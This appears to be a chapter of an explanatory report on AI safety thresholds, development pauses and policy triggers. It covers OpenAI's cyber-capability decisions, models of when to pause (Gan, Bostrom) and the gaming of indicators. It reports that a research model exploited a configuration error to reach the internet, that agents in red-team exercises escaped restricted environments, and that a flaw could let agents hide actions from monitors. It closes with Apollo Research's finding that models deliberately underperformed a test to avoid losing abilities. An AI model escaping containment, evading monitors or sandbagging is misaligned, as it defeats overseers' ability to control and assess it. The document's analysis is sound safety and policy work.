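The summer's pauses came before the declaration on 1 September, so the declaration did not trigger them. The largest run had already restarted four days earlier. The threshold prompted the company to act on 7 August, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the steps, which included isolated testing environments, stronger protection for the model's files, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. Waiting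 for firm evidence would have delayed them by 25 days. Acting early was sensible because the threshold is slow to confirm, and the first steps were much easier to reverse than a theft of the model or an attack by it.

Confirming that a model has crossed a capability threshold takes more judgment than reading a water level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen answers during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in browser software disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then watched it break out of a protected browser and take full control of a protected operating system. OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra was Critical. A different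 panel might have disagreed about how many systems count as "many", and a test score would not have settled that disagreement.

#### Harm below the threshold

The Hugging Face attack happened before any model had reached the Critical threshold. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High. The attack therefore counts as a miss for the Critical threshold, which was designed to detect what a model can do, whereas the harm came from agents doing something nobody had asked for. OpenAI also admits that its monitoring had not covered all the training and testing in which models used tools. In August, it concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework.

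The pause that began on 20 September had a similar cause. A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. The company also says it found no easy route to the internet that agents could have used while hiding from its monitors.

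So the 11 days were useful, though nobody knows whether a model would have exploited those flaws if training had continued. Two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

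A developer therefore needs at least two kinds of trigger, one based on what models can do and one based on what they have done. An incident is strong evidence, but it comes too late to prevent the harm it caused, so it works as a warning only if early incidents are small.

#### The time between thresholds

The High threshold could serve as the early trigger for work on Critical safeguards. Six months passed between OpenAI's first High model and the day it could no longer rule out Critical. A 12-month safeguards programme that began at High would have been half finished by then. OpenAI says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch in between, but the summer's delays suggest that this was not quite enough. If the next step up takes no longer, any protection that needs a year must start before the threshold meant to trigger it is reached.

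OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards to be good enough. In the company's tests, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI relies on further layers, such as separate classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts, to catch the attempts that the model doesn't refuse. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

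By late October, OpenAI had released a second model that meets the Critical threshold, GPT-6.1 Terra. Help Net Security reports that it keeps the protections built for Astra and is available to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers, at half the price of the earlier Terra model. A threshold of this kind doesn't keep a capability rare, because once the safeguards exist, the developer can release more models that use them. Protection then depends on how well the safeguards work.

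#### From incidents to regular reviews

In November, OpenAI described a more regular system in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee them. The reviews depend on the stage of work instead of a test score, so they take place even if every indicator looks normal. But the company still measures the danger, interprets the results and can rewrite the rule. It also stands to lose from a delay, which gives it a reason to read doubtful evidence favourably.

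No specific incident or concern prompted Anthropic's latest delay, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. In that account, he gave no measurable standard for satisfactory progress, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic has met it.

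He also asked for laws that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* describes another of his proposals, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its future models. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day version. A fixed wait creates lead time without anyone having to predict the doubling time. It helps only with responses that can be completed during the wait, and few of the safeguards that OpenAI built over the summer could have been completed in 14 days.

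According to the same WPXI report, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that means the doubling time has halved, the lead-time formula squares the fraction of the critical level at which the trigger must be set, so a trigger that was right at 30 percent would now have to be at about 9 percent. Developers who review their thresholds once a year could easily be too late.

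#### A shared indicator

Each developer's thresholds apply only to itself, so a cautious company can fall behind a careless one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes thresholds for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before going beyond each one. The main requirement at the first threshold would concern how well people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

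The proposed indicator is *perplexity*, used alongside other evaluations. It measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If p1 to pn are the probabilities that the model gave to the pieces that actually came next,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p1 + … + ln pn)/n)

A model that always gives the right piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity has no maximum score for improving models to reach, as some tests do, although it can't fall below 1.

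Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a trigger for a whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories. He also says that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at cyberattacks while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, and outsiders can't check them. The proposal includes an indicator and outlines an action, but it has no agreed threshold, requires nobody to act, and leaves open who would enforce the limits.

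### Automatic triggers or regular reassessment

Sarma and colleagues at RAND doubt that governments should treat such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these events. Sarma and colleagues give three reasons: a meaningful threshold is hard to specify in advance, people dispute its significance once a system crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. They value indicators for providing a shared vocabulary and a structure for continuing assessment.

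The second reason fits what happened with Astra, where the company had to weigh several kinds of evidence. But the examinations are weak evidence against triggers, because no government had promised to do anything when a machine passed one, and nobody had been assigned to act. OpenAI did have a rule, and in August people acted on it within a day of concluding that the threshold might have been reached. But that was the company's own rule, and one case can't show that governments would behave the same way.

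An automatic trigger is most useful when delay is harmful and a mistaken response is easy to reverse. The 30-minute rule for pausing a suspicious training run meets both conditions, and so does a small cash payment before a flood. A law that closed an industry once a test score passed a certain number would meet only the first, so a review by people who can consider the circumstances would be safer. An authority can also combine a trigger with a review, using an automatic first step to limit the danger while the review takes place.

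RAND's recommendations are close to this. Despite their doubts, Sarma and colleagues want governments to set explicit triggers for reassessing their plans, such as an AI system that can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or the automation of more than half of AI research. They also warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

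The indicator should match the type of policy. Security measures should respond to capabilities demonstrated before a model's release, because a model that could help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Support for workers can respond to observed effects, such as lost jobs and falling wages, but governments have to prepare it before those effects appear, because expanding unemployment insurance and retraining programmes takes years of legislation and administration.

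A trigger for reassessment also needs a deadline, or the review can use up the time the trigger was meant to provide. Suppose a government starts a review when AI can complete a two-week software project, about 80 hours of work, and wants new rules in force before AI can complete a year's work, about 2,000 hours. The length of task AI can complete would have to double 4.6 times to get from the first point to the second. If it doubles every four months, the government has about 19 months for the review, the legislation and the hiring of inspectors. If it doubles every seven months, the government has about 32 months. If the rules take a year to put into practice, the government has to finish both the review and the legislation within seven months on the faster trend.

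## When to pause AI development

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The following week, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four ways the government could slow down American companies.

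In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development. As Gan (2026) summarises his case in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, slower gains in capability could add a year or two for testing AI systems, understanding what happens inside them, and making them pursue the goals their developers intend. Amodei also argues that today's models have made this safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

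If AI development can be paused for only a year or two, someone has to choose when. An early pause stops work on systems that still pose little danger. Waiting longer gives researchers stronger systems to study during the pause, but those systems are also more dangerous to run.

### Four ways to slow down

| Option | Example | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | That nobody trains or improves models |
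| Minimum shares | At least 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | How companies use their computing power |
| Older models for research | Only AI systems trained at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which systems work on AI research |
| Risk limit | Each company may cause at most a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month | The risk itself, as independent assessors judge it |

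The AI Futures Project would start with the pause, which needs almost no preparation, and work towards the risk limit, which needs the most. In between, it would use either minimum shares or the rule about older models, but not both. It wants the safety research published because auditors would struggle to distinguish it from research that makes models more capable. Publication would discourage companies from disguising capability research as safety research, because they would be paying for results that every competitor could use.

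In principle the group prefers the risk limit, because it rewards anything that lowers risk. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make the next model serve the current one's aims. Withdrawing the model would lower risk more than working slowly, and a risk limit gives the company a reason to withdraw it. However, the limit depends on how well the assessors judge risk. Companies would pressure them, and a government could misuse their verdicts to punish a company it disliked.

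The group gives these numbers "for the sake of example". At full speed, AI takes 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes control from people on the way. The risk limit lowers that chance to about 40 percent. The US can delay for about a year before China catches up. The group developed the proposals in about a week and calls them tentative.

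### Two dangers and one protection

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University (not Joshua Gans, who modelled learning by use), used these numbers to model when to pause. The model begins when the Automated Coder arrives, so a pause "at the start" means a pause at that milestone, not today. The AI Futures Project members' median forecasts for the milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

The model works with the *hazard*, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Part of the hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability. This *state hazard* builds up with every month of use. The rest comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. This *step hazard* depends on how far capability advances, however long the advance takes. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both:

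hazard = (h + k × speed)·exp(−S)

Here h is the monthly danger of operating the current model, k is the danger per unit of capability gained, speed is the capability gained per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising S by 0.693 halves the hazard.

A company that takes twice as long to make the same advances faces the same total step hazard, but twice as much state hazard. If it learns nothing about safety in the extra time, going slowly makes a catastrophe more likely.

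The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazard over all the months, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A probability of 75 percent corresponds to H = 1.386.

### What a month's pause is worth

Suppose a company stops advancing for a month and then continues exactly as it would have done. Let w be the state hazard of the model it keeps running during that month, m the safety knowledge it gains, and A the cumulative hazard that still lies ahead. The pause adds w to the total. The new knowledge multiplies all the later hazard by exp(−m), which is close to 1 − m when m is small, so it removes about mA. The net saving is

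value of a month = mA − w

In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent of computing power gives m = 0.086, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. At the start, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so the net benefit of a one-month pause is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. That pause would lower the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent.

The value of a pause falls as development proceeds, because less hazard remains and the current model becomes more dangerous to operate. Progress accelerates in the scenario, so three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months. A one-month pause is harmful if it starts at month 15.9 of 18 or later.

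The table applies Gan's formulas to four start dates. The last column covers a 12-month pause in which the company also moves its research computing power to safety. Safety research then has 11 times its usual computing power but, because of diminishing returns, produces knowledge only 2.16 times as fast.

| Pause starts | Hazard still ahead (A) | Monthly hazard of standing still (w) | Value of a month | Probability of catastrophe with a 12-month safety pause |
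|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 15% |
| Month 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 31% |
| Month 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 50% |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 81% |

A pause at the start cuts the probability from 75 to 15 percent, but the same pause in month 17 would raise it to 81 percent. Pausing that late would mean keeping a highly dangerous model for a year, with little advancement left to make safer using the new knowledge.

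These figures depend on how much safety research lowers the hazard, which nobody has measured. Gan assumed that research is productive enough for a 12-month pause with the usual safety work to leave a 40 percent risk. The 40 percent is the AI Futures Project's guess about its risk limit, and Gan chose to apply it to a pause. The model therefore can't confirm that a pause would work this well, but it shows how the benefit changes with the start date under that assumption. The study is a working paper from November 2026. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and reports having checked all of it.

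### If stronger models are better to study

The table of start dates assumes that a month of research is equally productive at any stage and that its results keep working on every later model. But researchers may learn more from stronger models, and a method that works on today's models may fail on later ones. Gan varied both assumptions for the 12-month pause with extra safety research, adjusting the hazards to keep the risk without a pause at 75 percent.

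| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best start | Reduction if the pause starts at once | Reduction at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
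| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps only when both assumptions change, and even then the gain is small, because starting nine months too early loses only 3.1 points. With Gan's original assumptions, starting at month 15 instead of month 0 loses about 35 points. The two figures come from different versions of the model, but the difference is large enough that starting early is safer for someone unsure which version is right.

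Pausing today would not necessarily be better than pausing at the Automated Coder. The risk of standing still at that point is only 0.002 a month, so pausing earlier could reduce it very little. An earlier pause would also lose some of its benefit if knowledge gained early fades.

Many people put the starting risk far below 75 percent. Gan cites forecasters at Samotsvety, who gave 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers' median answers to questions about the risk were 5 to 10 percent. If all the hazards shrink in proportion, mA and w both shrink, so the best start date stays the same, but the pause reduces risk by much less. With the same proportional effect, a 12-month safety pause at the start would cut a risk of 25 percent to about 3 percent, one of 10 percent to 1.2 percent, and one of 5 percent to 0.6 percent. The pause would delay the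 benefits of AI by a year in each case, even though it would lower a 5 percent risk by only 4.4 percentage points.

### The four options in the model

Gan also compared the four options, giving each a year of delay. The table shows how many percentage points each option cuts from the 75 percent risk under different assumptions about safety research. A minus sign means the option increases the risk.

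| Assumption | Minimum shares | Pause, computing power to safety | Pause, computing power to customers | Risk limit | Older models for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's main scenario | 58.6 | 54.8 | 12.3 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| Productivity a quarter as high | 15.3 | 20.8 | 6.4 | −24.5 | −12.1 |
| Productivity triples by the end | 63.2 | 55.3 | 13.4 | 65.0 | 18.9 |
| Half of early knowledge lost | 47.2 | 41.9 | 9.5 | −1.9 | −0.1 |

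(The safety pause does slightly worse here than the 60.2 points in the previous table because the company returns to research with its full share of computing power, so it has less time to learn during the remaining development.)

Sending all the computing power freed by a pause to customers, as in the AI Futures Project's simplest option, gives up more than three quarters of the pause's benefit. How that computing power is used therefore matters more than the exact month the pause begins.

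The risk limit is the group's favourite, but it does poorly in the main scenario. It slows development mostly near the end, when the models are dangerous to operate, and in this scenario safety research is no more productive then than earlier. If research productivity triples by then, the risk limit does better than any other option in the table. The AI Futures Project expects this kind of improvement, arguing that time late in development is more valuable because smarter AI systems can help with the research. Gan's version of the limit is narrower than the group's. A company in the model can respond only by slowing down and doing more safety research, but a real company could switch to a safer design.

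A government may want to promise both a limit on risk and a limit on delay. In the scenario, without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as hazardous as the limit allows, so the company has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If all its computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes about 17. The company has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the year of delay. Since 17 months is about 57 percent of 30, no plan can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, whenever the pause begins. Gan found a plan that keeps both if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed value. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a government that makes both promises today may have to break at least one.

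### What customers would lose

Gan estimates the economic cost of a pause as the value of the AI services that customers would lose. The estimate assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that a company running at full speed uses 45 percent of it to serve customers. It also assumes that the quality of a given amount of service rises tenfold between the Automated Coder and the end of the period. The monthly value is the square root of quality multiplied by the computing power that serves customers, and Gan discounts later benefits by 3 percent a year.

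By Gan's formula, the 12-month safety pause at the start reduces the value of services by about 3.6 percent over five years, and by about 35 percent over the first two. Customers keep their usual share of computing power during the pause but wait a year longer for each improvement. When development resumes, the company has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat its original schedule with an eighth of that power instead of half and give most of the rest to customers.

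Stricter plans lose more value. If safety research is as productive as assumed, Gan's plan that keeps both promises and loses the least value starts with 7.5 months in which customers get nothing. It loses 4.1 percent of five-year value and about half of two-year value, and leaves an 8 percent risk. A plan designed for less productive research gives customers nothing for 30 months and loses 13 percent of five-year value. If the research turns out to be as productive as assumed for the first plan, this stricter plan leaves a 2 percent risk.

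The five-year losses look small because services grow so fast in the model that the first two years provide only about a fourteenth of the five-year total. A company that needs revenue next year to repay its loans could go bankrupt during a pause that reduces its customers' services by 3.6 percent over five years. The estimate also leaves out lost investment and the wider benefits of AI, such as new medicines. However, it treats the services of a full-speed company as certain, although in the scenario that company has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe before it finishes.

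### The cost of delay in lives

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) focuses on medical benefits and takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares the decision to develop it to a patient's choice about whether to have risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

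Without superintelligence, Bostrom assumes, people alive today have 40 more years on average. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, then launching at once raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. This startling figure comes mostly from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

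People can also wait for the risk to fall. Each year of waiting, one in 40 people dies and misses the longer life. Waiting is therefore worthwhile while a year's safety work lowers the risk by more than about 2.5 percentage points, or somewhat less if the risk is high, since many of those who die would not have survived the launch anyway. If p is the starting risk and it falls at a continuous rate r, the best delay is

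t = ln[p(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]/r

where m0 is the present death rate of 1/40 a year and m1 is the later rate of 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. The table shows the delays it gives. The last column uses the monthly fall of 8.3 percent from Gan's scenario, which compounds to 64 percent a year.

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 64% a year |
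|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 9 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.1 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.0 years |
| 75% | 7.9 years | 13.2 years | 3.4 years |

Moving quickly is better when the risk is already low or when waiting hardly reduces it. The longest delays are justified when the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace. When safety research is very productive, a short delay removes most of the risk that a long one would.

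If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, even Bostrom's premises support some delay at a starting risk of 5 percent. Much of the disagreement between the two papers is therefore about how fast safety research reduces risk, but they also include different losses. Gan leaves out deaths from ordinary causes, and Bostrom's basic model leaves out the danger of running powerful AI while waiting to launch a stronger system.

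A constant annual death rate of one in 40 also overstates the deaths that a short delay would cause. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1 percent of the world's population. The rate is this low because most people are not yet old. A one-year pause would therefore cause roughly a third as many deaths as the formula implies, though the difference shrinks for pauses of several decades.

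Other changes to the model move the launch date earlier or later. If people care less about distant years of life, they value the extra centuries less, so it makes sense to wait longer. If life after superintelligence would also be much better than life now, people lose more by waiting. Giving extra weight to the worst off usually favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

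#### A pause just before launch

In a more detailed model, Bostrom distinguishes the years before anyone can build such a system from the time between building it and fully deploying it. Safety research is moderately productive at first. Once the system exists, researchers can test it directly and use its abilities in their own work, so the risk falls very quickly for some weeks or months. Progress stays fast for about another year, then slows as researchers run out of easier problems.

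In many of these scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years after the system exists and before launching it. In some, it is also best to speed up the earlier stage to reach that point sooner. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The late pause does well because Bostrom assumes that safety research becomes much more productive once the system exists, and that the system does little harm while researchers study it. He acknowledges that near-superintelligent AI could make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, which would favour a shorter pause.

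Bostrom's choice to count only existing people affects the answer more than any of these details. It treats extinction as the loss of each living person's remaining years and gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. Someone who gives those generations even a little weight should accept much longer delays, because extinction would prevent them from existing, a far greater loss than a year's delay. *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom's 2003 paper, reached a similar conclusion, and the new paper leaves that perspective for later work.

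### Starting early or waiting

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing of AI development should begin at roughly the Automated Coder milestone. Its members disagree about whether to begin today. Some think starting now would clearly be good on average, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good.

One argument for pausing early is that a pause planned for later may never happen. The government might change its mind, or people might still be arguing about whether the Automated Coder has arrived when AI passes a more dangerous milestone. Commercial pressure against pausing may also be greater by then, because companies would be giving up larger and more immediate profits. Agreeing on a trigger in advance would help with the arguments about milestones, but a later government could still abandon the plan.

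Supporters of early action add that a first pause sets a precedent that makes the next one easier. Bostrom thinks it could make the next one harder, because if a pause comes before the danger is visible, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Both effects are plausible, and neither paper offers evidence on which is stronger. A precedent seems more likely to help if the first pause is short and produces something visibly useful, such as a published safety method or a working system of inspection.

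Acting early also builds the skills and rules that later action will need. Auditors need practice at checking how a company uses its computing power, and nobody has worked out which parts of its safety research the company could keep secret. But a government can build these skills and rules without stopping development. The AI Futures Project recommends piloting a rule that reserves 5 to 20 percent of computing power for safety research, and all its members support a moderate trial now. Winter and Bullock likewise reject the assumption that making AI safer requires slowing it down. The need to prepare for later action therefore strongly supports starting pilots immediately but only weakly supports an immediate pause.

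The main argument for waiting to pause is that stronger models are more useful to study. In Gan's model, this justifies a delay only if early knowledge also fades. But Gan tested only a gradual tripling of productivity, while Bostrom assumes a sudden jump, which is more favourable to a late pause. If the jump is real and large, the best date for a pause could be later than month 9.2.

However, a late pause has to begin at the right time, which may be hard to recognise. In Gan's scenario, AI covers the upper half of its capability range in the last three months. An agency that tests models every quarter could miss the whole period in which a late pause is still useful. A late pause also can't undo danger that has already occurred, and at full speed the hazard passes Gan's risk limit in month 13.1.

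The other argument for waiting is that a leading company or country can use its limited lead only once. Each month it pauses while systems are safer is a month it cannot pause when dangerous ones arrive. Bostrom finds it attractive for a leader to use its own lead to pause late in development, because such a pause needs no treaty or new regulator. The pause also ends when a competitor catches up, so it is less likely to turn into a permanent ban. But Bostrom notes that it is unclear which company is ahead and that any lead amounts to a few months.

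Delaying a pause doesn't necessarily preserve America's lead over China. American companies can't yet protect their models against theft by other governments, and the AI Futures Project points out that if they race ahead, China could steal the strongest models almost as soon as they exist. An early pause could give companies a larger lead later if they use it to improve their security, but if they only stop training, rivals will catch up.

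### The assumptions that decide the date

The outcome depends most on how productive safety research is. If the research produces nothing, a permanent slowdown makes the outcome worse, because the company spends longer with dangerous models. In Gan's scenario, minimum shares that delay the end by a year would then raise the probability of a catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points. The company's computing power grows during the pause, so the company then spends less time in the dangerous stages. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk.

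This small benefit depends on the assumption that a faster advance is no more dangerous than a slow one over the same distance. Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both worry that unused computing power could build up during a pause and lead to an explosive advance afterwards, giving people less time to notice problems. If they are right, a pause should come with a limit on how fast the company may catch up. Gan's main safety pause already has such a limit, because the company returns to its original schedule instead of using its extra computing power to go faster.

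The length of the takeoff also matters. If it lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best time to start a 12-month safety pause is still the beginning, as long as knowledge doesn't fade. If half of it fades, the best start moves to month 21.3. If productivity also triples, the best start moves to month 26.1, and waiting adds 6.2 points to the reduction, twice as much as with the shorter takeoff. Someone who expects slow progress therefore has a better reason to wait and more time to notice if they were wrong.

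Researchers could start measuring now how well safety knowledge carries over. They could take a method developed on an older AI system, apply it unchanged to a newer one, and compare how much dangerous behaviour it prevents in each. If most of the protection survives, there is less reason to save the available delay for later. If most of it disappears, an early pause would have to produce something more lasting than the methods, such as trained auditors or better security. These tests can't show how a method will perform on a system far more capable than any that exists, but they would replace one of the guesses in Gan's table with evidence.

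## How people respond to forecasts and announced triggers

The models of when to pause AI development assume that companies keep to the same schedule until the pause begins. But companies would probably hear about the pause months earlier, and could use that time to buy chips and train their largest models. A forecast based on their behavior before the announcement would miss this.

A model fitted to past data describes how people behaved under past policies. People base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so the fitted relationships can change when the policy does. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*, after Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. If companies expect the credit to begin next year, they put off purchases until then, and investment falls before it rises. An analyst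 whose data came from an unexpected credit would not predict the fall.

In the model of growing harm, suppose a government announces an intervention at time a and starts it at time s, and that people respond by adding g to the growth rate in between. The level at the horizon is then

X(T) = X0·exp(rT + g(s − a) − k(T − s))

In the example outbreak, an intervention in week 8 reduced new infections in week 20 to 2,450. If the government announces the intervention in week 4 and the weekly growth rate is 0.05 higher until it starts, new infections in week 20 rise to about 3,000. New infections in week T end up higher than with no intervention if the added growth before the start, g(s − a), exceeds the reduction afterwards, k(T − s). This is most likely for a weak measure announced long in advance. If the announcement makes people careful early, g is negative and infections fall further.

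Past data are still useful for relationships that don't depend on expectations, such as a disease's incubation period. For the rest, Lucas wanted economists to model people's decisions directly. The forecast then depends on a theory of what people want, which may also be wrong.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can change behaviour even if no policy comes with it. It is *self-defeating* if people's response makes it less accurate, as with the worst-case Ebola projections, and *self-fulfilling* if their response makes it come true. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that, under fairly general conditions, a public forecast can still be right if the forecaster allows for how people will react to it. The forecaster has to find a *fixed point*, a forecast that is still correct after people have responded to it.

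Suppose 100,000 people will catch a disease this winter if nobody publishes a forecast, and that every 10 infections in a published forecast make people careful enough to prevent 6. The outcome is then

infections = 100,000 − 0.6 × forecast

If the health ministry forecasts 100,000 cases, only 40,000 people fall ill. If it forecasts 40,000, people relax and 76,000 fall ill. The forecast matches the outcome only if the ministry publishes 62,500.

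A ministry that doesn't know the formula could publish each winter's result as the next winter's forecast. If the first forecast were 100,000, the results would be 40,000, 76,000, 54,400 and 67,400, approaching 62,500. But if every 10 forecast infections prevented 12, this method would fail. A correct forecast would still exist, at about 45,500, but a ministry that started at 50,000 would see 40,000, then 52,000, then 37,600, with larger swings each year.

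Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem for machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They proved that a model repeatedly retrained on the behaviour it has caused will settle down if people's reactions are weak enough. If the ministry judges its forecasts by squared error, "weak enough" means that each forecast infection prevents less than one real infection. They also showed that the resulting model need not be the one that would predict best once its influence on people is counted. An accurate forecast can still do harm. A lender that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely and seems to prove the lender right.

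Some situations have several fixed points, meaning forecasts that would prove correct after people respond to them. If depositors read that 5 percent of them will withdraw their money from a bank, 5 percent may do so, but if they read that everyone will, everyone may. Either forecast could prove correct, so a trusted forecaster who has to choose between them partly determines the outcome.

An announced trigger can make any single forecast wrong. Suppose a government promises to close schools if the official forecast exceeds 60,000 infections. There would be 80,000 infections with schools open and 30,000 with schools closed. Any forecast above 60,000 would be too high, because schools would close, and any forecast of 60,000 or less would be too low, because they would stay open. Grunberg and Modigliani's result doesn't apply here because it requires the response to change gradually, and this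 response jumps at the threshold. The forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing two forecasts, one with schools open and one with schools closed.

#### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Chipmakers gradually turned the forecast into a schedule. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps of what each generation of chips would require and when, so suppliers could design machines for chips that did not exist yet. Each company tried to keep pace with the forecast because it expected its competitors to, and Moore came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

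The target explains only part of the trend, which began before anyone aimed for it, and it couldn't remove physical limits. In 2015 Intel acknowledged that its pace had slowed to about two and a half years per generation. But for several decades, anyone extrapolating Moore's law was partly extrapolating a shared plan. Such a trend can be steadier than the underlying technology would suggest, and it can also break suddenly if companies stop believing in the plan.

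### Gaming a trigger

People who would lose from a restriction may rush to act before it starts. Under the US Endangered Species Act, landowners can lose the right to cut down trees where red-cockaded woodpeckers live. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael studied forest plots in North Carolina. The closer a plot was to known woodpecker colonies, the more likely its owner was to cut the trees, and to cut them young. The law therefore led landowners to destroy some of the habitat it was meant to protect. An AI company that expects a limit on new training runs has a similar reason to start its largest one early.

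Others keep the indicator just below the threshold. Many French labour regulations apply to companies with 50 or more employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found a large cluster of companies just below that size and a sharp drop at 50. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose limiting the computing power used to train AI, with inspectors tracking chips to enforce the limit. The paper's authors think this would work if governments adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it. As methods improve, a developer can train a more dangerous system without exceeding the limit.

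An AI system may also be able to keep an indicator low by underperforming on the test that measures it. In 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic test, along with documents saying that a high score would lead to some of their abilities being removed. Some models deliberately gave wrong answers. A developer that relies on capability tests therefore has to check for deliberate underperformance.

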